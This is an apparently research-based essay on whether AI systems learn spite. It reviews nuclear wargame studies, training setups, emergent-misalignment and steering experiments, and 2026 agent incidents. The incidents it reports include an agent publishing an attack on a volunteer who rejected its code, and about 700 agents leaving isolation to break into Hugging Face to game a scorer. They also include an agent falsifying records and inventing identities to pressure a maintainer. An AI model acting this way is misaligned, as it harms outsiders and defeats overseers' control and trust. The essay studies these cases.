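| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% |

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. As an adviser, it almost never recommended a nuclear attack, but in Payne's study it escalated to 450 or above in every game with a deadline. The rates are not directly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to escalate and a benchmark question gives it only one. Still, a fixed indifference to destruction or a strong wish to win wars would have shown up in both studies. The difference suggests that the goal and the rules mattered more than either preference.

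Alarming language seems to have had a smaller effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences describing a threat to the country's survival and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of answers in which GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or attacks rose from 13% to 17%. DeepSeek's share rose from 16% to 24%, and Gemini's did not change.

How often a model recommended escalation did not predict its answers to other questions. Gemini recommended against escalation more often than any other model but refused to cooperate on arms control in 69% of its answers. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 56%. Every model almost always advised against building nuclear weapons.

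Models also proposed deals when the format allowed it. The researchers repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option and asked the models what they would do instead. In 14 of 24 answers on arms control, the models rejected both original options and proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Payne's models had no way to make a binding offer of this kind.

### Imitating strategists and governments

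Across all eight models, 31% of answers chose a nuclear threat or attack when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States in otherwise identical situations. A preference for winning wars would not explain this difference, because it should apply to either country.

The models were probably drawing on what they had learned about each government. In the sample with the extra option, a quarter of the answers on China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may make for good advice, since some states do threaten early nuclear use.

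Models may also imitate strategic theory. *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026), a blog essay, argues that this literature contains much about how to threaten and escalate but little about how a state accepts a loss. That would explain why Payne's models wrote fluently about credibility and escalation ladders. But Payne's prompts mentioned escalation control and rungs, and he adapted his list of actions from the strategist Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. His game may therefore have supplied some of the vocabulary.

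Imitation alone also doesn't make every nuclear crisis escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which two nuclear states had a bitter border dispute. Earlier studies by Rivera's team and Payne had led them to expect escalation, but the AI players avoided war for several turns, although there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then raised the stakes, for example by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

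The language a model reasons in may also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models command a state with nuclear weapons against one without them. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The payoffs were the same in both languages, so a love of winning does not explain the difference. If Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is more hostile to their use, the models may be imitating it, but they may also reason differently in a language that makes up less of their training text.

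### What simulated wars cannot show

Wargames do no real damage, and a model may be able to tell that it is playing one. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* reports that several of nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers described the same decision as a move in an academic game. A launch in a game is therefore weak evidence that a model would advise a real one. Restraint in a game also doesn't guarantee restraint elsewhere, as GPT-5.2's change under deadlines suggests.

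The benchmark is closer to how governments might use models. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use AI to support decisions. However, the benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and its fixed options leave out private talks and consulting allies.

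Chance also affects the results. In the benchmark, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Payne's 21 games are spread across many combinations of models and scenarios, so a single unusual choice could determine how a model appears to behave in a given combination.

### How to separate the explanations

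Researchers could test whether a model values victory or fighting for its own sake by offering it points in place of a war. Suppose a state that goes to war has an even chance of winning 100 points and loses 10 points either way, so fighting is worth 40 points on average. A model that only pursues points should accept any peaceful offer above 40. A model that holds out for 55 may value victory at an extra 30 points, which it expects to get half the time, or it may value fighting itself at 15 points whoever wins. Researchers could tell which by raising the chance of victory to 80%. The war would then be worth 70 points on average, so a model that valued victory would hold out for 94 and one that valued fighting would hold out for 85.

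A model could also reject 41 points because it likes gambles. As with the coin toss for a disputed prize, offering it a lottery with the same odds and cost as the war would show whether it wanted the gamble or the victory.

Researchers could also keep the score the same but increase the number of deaths in the story, first among the model's own people and then among its rival's. A model that likes inflicting harm would become more willing to fight as the rival's deaths rose. Because the deaths are imaginary, the researchers could also make the war use up something the model needs, such as server time for its next task. A model that ignored the deaths but avoided losing server time would be giving weight only to losses that affect its own work.

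| Change to the game | What the model does | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|
| The rival offers slightly more than a war is worth | Still fights | Victory value or a liking for fighting |
| Many more people die, but the score stays the same | Fights as often as before | Weak concern for simulated destruction |
| The model can concede in secret on the last turn | Concedes more | Concern for reputation |
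| Two companies have the same dispute with the same payoffs | Fights less | Imitation of strategic literature |
| The prompt no longer tells the model to win | Stops escalating | Goal set by the prompt |

More than one explanation could be true of the same model, so researchers would have to make these changes one at a time. They would need about 700 independent runs of each version to be reasonably confident of detecting a fall in the rate of fighting from 15% to 10%.

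## How training can produce or reduce hostile preferences

A wargame can show that a model escalates, but a lasting preference for fighting would have to come from training. Training seems to change how models treat one another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 standard games and found rates of cooperation from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Selfish players also refuse to cooperate, so these figures do not measure hostility. But if training can change cooperation this much, probably without developers intending it, it might change hostility too.

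### Four routes to spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways training could make an AI system spiteful. The training setups below illustrate each one.

Training can reward spite because it makes other agents give way, as in economists' models where players can see one another's preferences. This could happen if a developer trained a population of negotiating agents on games like chicken, and the agents met often enough to learn one another's habits.

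Training can also favor spite when agents are rewarded for outperforming each other. Suppose a developer runs eight trading agents in one simulated market and copies only the one that finishes with the most money. An agent can then win by ruining the leader instead of earning more. An agent that wanted its competitors to fail would do well even if they never reacted to it. Ranking teams instead of individuals could produce spite toward outsiders in the same way.

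A system can learn spite from people. A developer might train an agent to copy human negotiators, some of whom punish the other side after a deal has collapsed. The simplest way for the agent to reproduce this behavior may be to want revenge. Human negotiators also often overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss, so an agent that copies them could learn to treat every negotiation as a contest, even if they wish nobody harm.

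Finally, a system can learn something reasonable and apply it too widely. A developer might reward a security agent for disabling machines that attack its network. If the agent learned that harming attackers is good in itself, it might keep damaging them long after the attack ended.

### Ranking agents against one another

The case against relative scores rests mostly on theory. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) summarizes a 2003 model by Morgan and Steiglitz that subtracts β times the opponent's payoff from the agent's own. As β rises from 0 to 1, selection shifts from the agent's own payoff to its lead over its opponent.

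Suppose an agent's training score is its own points minus β times its opponent's points, and it can give up 1 point to make its opponent lose 5. Doing so changes its score by 5β − 1, so spiteful agents spread once β is above 0.2. When all the agents have become spiteful, each loses 6 points per meeting and none has a lead. A small relative component in a training score can therefore select for spite if agents lose little by harming their opponents.

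A direct test would train the same agents twice, once on their own scores and once on their lead over rivals, and then measure how much they would give up to do harm. Researchers do not seem to have published such a test. *Agon* (2026) describes a setup that could be used for the training part. One language model writes a solution to a problem, and then a second model tries the same problem. In one version the second model earns 2 points for a correct answer, and in the other it earns an extra point if its rival was wrong. Both versions also share another reward term.

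The extra point rewards a model for its rival's failure, but the rival has already finished, so the model cannot cause the failure. It can only try to solve what the rival could not. Relative scores select for spite only when an agent can lower its rival's score, as Kanchi's agents could by canceling each other's jobs. But Kanchi put the scoring rule in a prompt and did not train the models on it.

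Competitive training can cause harm without any hostility. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The models misled their audiences rather than their rivals, so these figures do not show whether the models came to want their rivals to fail.

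### Learning revenge from stories

There is much better evidence that models can learn vengeful behavior from human examples. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment with 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In some, the person asking turns rude and insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers took OpenAI's finished GPT-4.1 model and trained it further on the stories (fine-tuning), then tested it as an ordinary assistant on subjects the stories did not cover.

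After training on 6,000 stories, 100 of them vengeful, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. After training only on stories without revenge, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, the model gave careful advice until the user insulted it, then recommended bypassing the breaker.

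This behavior fits a punitive preference, but the model gave up nothing to cause the harm, so the experiment cannot show how much it valued causing harm. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, showed the same pattern less clearly, because even without the vengeful stories it sometimes gave harmful advice after an insult. It apparently took the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice and tried to please the user.

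When helpful and dismissive characters in the training stories had different habits, the model mostly picked up those of the helpful ones, whom it resembled. It also absorbed attitudes that no character stated. In another set of stories, a helper showed its dislike of spreadsheet work only through body language, and the model trained on those stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

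### Narrow training and broad hostility

Accidental generalization also has experimental support. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, on code with security flaws. The model began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on flawed code presented as teaching material. The model may therefore have responded to the bad intent that the flawed code implied, although researchers still dispute the cause.

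Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets, then tested them on subjects outside the training data for eight kinds of bad behavior, including anti-human sentiment. They measured each change in a model's rate of bad answers as a share of the largest increase possible, so a change of 0.5 means the model moved halfway from its original rate to giving such answers every time.

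For anti-human sentiment, the average change was 0.46 in Ministral-3-14B, 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B, about 0.24 in four other models, 0.07 in Gemma-4-31B and zero in Qwen3.8-27B. Comparison models trained on harmless answers to the same questions barely changed. The highest and lowest figures may be misleading. Ministral also became less capable, which could explain some of its bad answers, and the training method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture.

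Studies disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable to emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, while *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a larger effect in bigger models, with consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. In that study, models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance.

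These tests score what a model writes. A model loses nothing by writing that humanity should die out, so we cannot tell from its answers whether it has a hostile preference or a habit of writing like a villain. The kind of harmful behavior also varies with the training data. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice gave directly harmful recommendations.

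### Steering a model toward or away from malice

Researchers can also change a model's character without new training data, using a method called steering. They find a pattern of internal activity, called a direction, that goes with a trait, and strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model runs. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic's fellows program, did this in *Persona vectors* (2025) for several traits, including one they called "evil".

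*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies misalignment caused by narrow training. Removing a small set of directions from a model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero and made its answers more coherent. Adding the same directions to a model that had received no bad training made it misaligned, and larger doses made it more misaligned.

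Steering seems to work less well for correcting a model after harmful training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and that steering it toward honesty afterwards lowered the rate only to between 21% and 24%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different steering directions. Neither measured spite, so it is uncertain whether removing a malicious character would also remove a willingness to give something up to make a rival worse off.

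### The pain direction

The experiment that looks most like evidence of a preference for inflicting harm used a different direction in models' internal activity. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) compared this activity on sentences about pain with activity on sentences about fear, anger, bad events and harmless bodily sensations. They found a direction specific to pain in all 25 open models they examined. They then fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models to stop denying that they had feelings, steered them along this direction, and made them choose between two buttons.

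The models chose between two buttons, one that would permanently delete the user's poems and photographs of their children and one that did nothing. Neither button benefited the model. Without steering, the two larger models never chose the deletion. Under the pain direction, the 32-billion-parameter model chose it 75% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter model 51% of the time, compared with 13% and 11% under random directions of the same strength. When the choice was between deleting the photographs and deleting the user's spam folder, the 32-billion-parameter model deleted the photographs 94% of the time.

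Tagliabue and colleagues do not interpret this as a preference for harm. The steered model chose to delete its own weights as often as the user's photographs, which spite toward others would not explain. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts, and it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. A desire for relief does not seem to explain its choices either, since it pressed a free pain-relief button less often than the unsteered model did (56% against 86%).

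Steering may reduce the weight a model gives to consequences, which would leave it nearly indifferent to destruction. Indifference alone would not explain the steered model's choice, because an indifferent model would have chosen between the photographs and the spam folder roughly at random. Something drew the steered model toward the worse option, though it may not have been a wish for the outcome.

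The effect depended on artificial conditions. At half the steering strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, choices depended on which button came first. Tagliabue and colleagues also tested the model without steering, using 140 conversations in which users insulted, manipulated or dismissed it. It never chose the harmful button in 560 trials.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, independently reproduced part of the result. When the 32-billion model could either delete the photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials under the pain direction and 29% under a sadness direction. Ferrara tested the model as released, so the fine-tuning did not cause the behavior.

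Ferrara also asked models whether anything about their state had changed. In 2,880 steered trials, the same model never reported being in pain, though a simple detector reading its internal activity could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly. Two AI systems that asked about each other's motives to establish trust could therefore miss a state that makes one of them dangerous. A system with access to the other's internal activity could detect that state if it knew what to look for.

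### Proposed remedies

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests several changes to training, each aimed at one or more of the four routes. Developers could select agents by their own scores instead of their rank, or reward agents for benefiting others. In the example where an agent can give up 1 point to make its opponent lose 5, suppose each agent's score is its lead over its opponent. The developer could stop rewarding spite by adding more than 0.8 of the opponent's points to each agent's score.

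Developers could also replace zero-sum games, and games like chicken, with tasks that teach the same skills. The center makes an exception for cases where this would interfere with safety methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate reduced reward hacking when a weak judge, which could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself, rewarded a stronger model. The paper measured reward hacking as a decline in the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Developers who keep debate for this reason could test whether it makes models more spiteful in other settings.

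To stop systems learning spite from people, developers could filter human data and tell the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in negotiations. The story experiment suggests that a filter would have to be very thorough. If a dataset contained 2,000 vengeful stories and a filter caught 95% of them, 100 would remain, which was enough in the experiment to make the model sabotage 16% of rude users. The filter should be strictest about revenge by kind and helpful characters, since the assistant copies them most. Filtering out revenge by villains may matter less.

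The center's last suggestion is to search for inputs that bring out spite and penalize the spiteful responses. The search is necessary because a model may be hostile only when something triggers it. The model trained on 100 vengeful stories, for example, would have passed any test that used only polite users. But penalties may hide hostility without removing it. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some remedies for emergent misalignment do this, leaving a model that passes the standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts.

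### Worse deals and uncertain final goals

One objection to reducing spite is that rivals will offer worse deals to a system they know to be less spiteful. The center doubts that rivals would notice or respond. It also points out that reducing spite matters most if developers fail to give a system the goals they intended, and in that case the worse deals would go to a misaligned system, whose weakness would harm people less. This second reply is weaker if every developer adopts the remedies, because well-aligned systems would then be less spiteful too. But less spite can also help a system, as it helped A in the earlier example where A had to guess B's cost of war. The center considers the remedies moderately more likely to do good than harm.

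The center is less sure that these methods would work on a misaligned system at all. A system might first acquire rough motives, such as harming agents that refuse its demands, and later combine them into a settled goal. Once it understood its training, it would behave well so that training didn't change that goal before developers released the system. To prevent spite, developers would have to predict which motives a given kind of training produces and how those motives turn into the settled goal. The center does not claim that anyone can do either.

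Alternatively, the order of training might not matter, and a system's goal might depend only on what training rewards overall and which goals neural networks learn most easily. Rewarding absolute scores could then still reduce spite, but only if the system came to want something close to what training rewarded. It would not help if the system pursued an unrelated goal and pretended otherwise.

Some later results suggest that early training has lasting effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterward. This worked even with activity from the version that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Tagliabue and colleagues likewise found the pain direction in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Filtering the text used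 in early training may therefore matter more than changing the games models play later. But these experiments measured answers and internal activity in models that developers could keep changing freely, so they do not show what would happen to a system protecting a goal of its own.

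## Incidents with deployed AI agents and the motives behind them

AI agents have already harmed people and companies that had nothing to do with their tasks. Three incidents from 2026 have fairly detailed public accounts. In two of them, researchers were testing the agents, but the agents' actions still reached real outsiders.

### A coding agent's attack on a volunteer

In February 2026, a coding agent offered a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Matplotlib does not let AI agents submit code on their own, and *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) reports that the project closed the contribution on February 11 under that rule. Willison (2026) writes on his blog that the agent responded with a link to a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who had turned it down. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping"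 and got facts wrong.

The agent attacked the person who had rejected its code, as a vengeful agent would, but it may also have been trying to pressure him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents found through public sources, interprets it the same way. Nobody knows whether the agent would still have attacked him if his decision had been final and it had nothing to gain.

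The agent's later behavior fits an attempt to apply pressure slightly better than revenge. It published an apology and attacked nobody else, although it kept offering code to other projects. However, its operator had told it to "act more professional" after the criticism began, so it may have been following instructions. The original post also stayed online after the apology.

The operator, who came forward anonymously, called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's character came from a text file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". The file also contained instructions not to let people or other AI systems bully it, but not to be obnoxious either.

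These instructions explain why the agent pushed back, but not why it attacked a volunteer's reputation. They resemble the prompts in Payne's wargames that warned models against backing down. Such instructions can apparently lead an agent to retaliate even when its operator hasn't asked it to. The agent may have written some of them itself, because OpenClaw, the software it ran on, invites agents to edit the file that contains them. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared.

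Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. His best evidence that the agent acted without direction is that the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued day and night. But nobody can check the operator's account, and one sentence in it reads "I did tell it what to say", probably because the operator left out "not". *No One to Blame* (2026) says that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the post.

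### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main account of their motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

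Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not simply submit the answers, because they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had found them. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain information about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. If the agents had known this, they would presumably have cheated on the test and left Hugging Face alone.

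METR had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
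| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The list does not include hostility to Hugging Face, but it might have left out a rare motive, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. Even if none of the 100 agents was hostile, up to about 3% of similar agents could be, or about 20 of the 700.

The agents' behavior is further evidence that they did not want to cause harm for its own sake. One found that it could delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines but held back on ethical grounds, although it kept using stolen credentials. Another refused to join the attack. An agent that had helped start the attack vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this manipulation of a real person.

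METR found that agents' scruples about the attack rarely changed what they did. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents seem to have cared somewhat about not harming outsiders, but much less than about passing the test. None alerted a human, and METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it.

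The agents treated one another much better, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information that only others could use. Unlike the agents that Kanchi scored against a rival, these agents had nothing to gain from one another's failure.

The agents' quarrels did not turn into feuds, at least in the examples METR gives. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, it admitted the mistake, and agents began signing messages to prove who had sent them. Another agent suspected that someone careless or malicious had overwritten a shared file. It planned to restore the file and block further changes, and did not mention punishment. Payne's models never admitted their accidents, but those models were enemies, while the agents METR describes shared a goal.

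METR's investigation had important limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove unpublished information from the report, although METR says the report mentions every important removal. The investigators did not examine how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They also could not question the model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as a research prototype that was never meant for release.

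The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had carried out about 5% of the activity. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reporting on, and in one case its report did not clearly identify an agent's conduct as malicious. This bias would make it likely to miss hostility.

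Angry language might have been one sign of it, given Liu and colleagues' results. In a reply to comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one of the investigators said that excitement seemed common but that they had not studied emotional language systematically.

### False identities and an open-source maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models on simulated hacking challenges 122 times in all, with open internet access and the developers' safety filters for hacking switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

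In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

The agent's reaction to being challenged is the best evidence of its motives. It edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It wanted the maintainer's approval, and AISI describes no attempt to punish the maintainer for withholding it. The matplotlib agent responded to a similar obstacle by attacking the reputation of the person responsible.

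AISI attributes the behavior to persistent pursuit of the task. Setup errors made some runs look impossible to complete within the intended limits, as with the broken tasks in ExploitGym. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary before.

AISI does not know how well the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, its conduct is weak evidence of how much it would mind harming a person. The same doubt applies to the models in wargames, but less to the attack on Hugging Face, where many agents recognized that they had gone beyond their test.

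### How much case reports can show

In these incidents, agents with internet access and a hard task found ways to harm outsiders that nobody had suggested to them. Kanchi's models did not do this in her experiment.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how common any motive is. AISI reported how many runs it had examined, but nobody knows how many coding agents have had their work rejected without publishing an attack. Public cases could also leave out the kinds of spite that are hardest to see, because people can only report incidents they notice. A blog post naming its target is easy to notice, but an agent that quietly damaged a rival's files might be mistaken for a faulty program.

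Most of the information comes from the organizations and people involved. OpenAI supplied the transcripts for METR's investigation. AISI investigated itself and declined interview requests from Scientific American, although it plans an outside review with METR. The matplotlib case rests largely on the accounts of the victim, Shambaugh, and an anonymous operator. Press coverage added errors, including, according to Shambaugh, quotes attributed to him in Ars Technica that an AI system had invented. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warns that people were behind much of the supposed agent activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

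The experiments on models' explanations suggest that an agent's written reasoning may not reveal its real motive. The reasoning logged in the Hugging Face attack is probably more reliable than most. The agents tried to falsify records of their actions to fool the scorer, but they showed no interest in altering their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer would not read it. They wrote openly about cheating, so they had little reason to hide any dislike of Hugging Face.

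More cases would help if investigators examined them in the same way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst ones, including how those motives arose in training. To identify spite, investigators would also need to record whether an agent gave anything up to cause harm. None of the three accounts shows an agent doing so.

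### Disregard for damage compared with spite

On this evidence, disregard for damage is a more immediate danger than revenge. It was enough to lead about 700 agents to attack a company that had done nothing to them, and it also explains AISI's case. The matplotlib post is the only one of the three incidents that might have been revenge, and it came from a single agent with a combative character file.

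Disregard can also be easier to correct than spite, because a spiteful agent would have a reason to do harm however clear its task was. Developers could give agents solvable tasks, tell them how scoring works and restrict their internet access. AISI is already tightening internet access and checking that its tasks are solvable. Agents misbehaved even in some runs with a solvable task, so better tasks would probably not be enough without the restrictions.

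An agent that disregards the damage it causes may stop when that damage is no longer useful. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on July 12, which METR attributes partly to the lack of useful information about the scorer. Activity also fell because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators, so the agents did not simply decide to stop.

Indifference usually leaves room for a settlement, but Hugging Face had no chance to bargain before the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. The agents were also looking for information that Hugging Face probably did not have. OpenAI could easily have prevented the attack by explaining the scoring, but no agent asked about it.

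A spiteful agent might do more damage with the same access. The agent that could have deleted Hugging Face's machines had nothing to gain from doing so, and even a little concern for the company was enough to stop it. A spiteful agent would have wanted to delete them. None of the three cases shows a spiteful agent, but the attack on Hugging Face shows how much access one might have.
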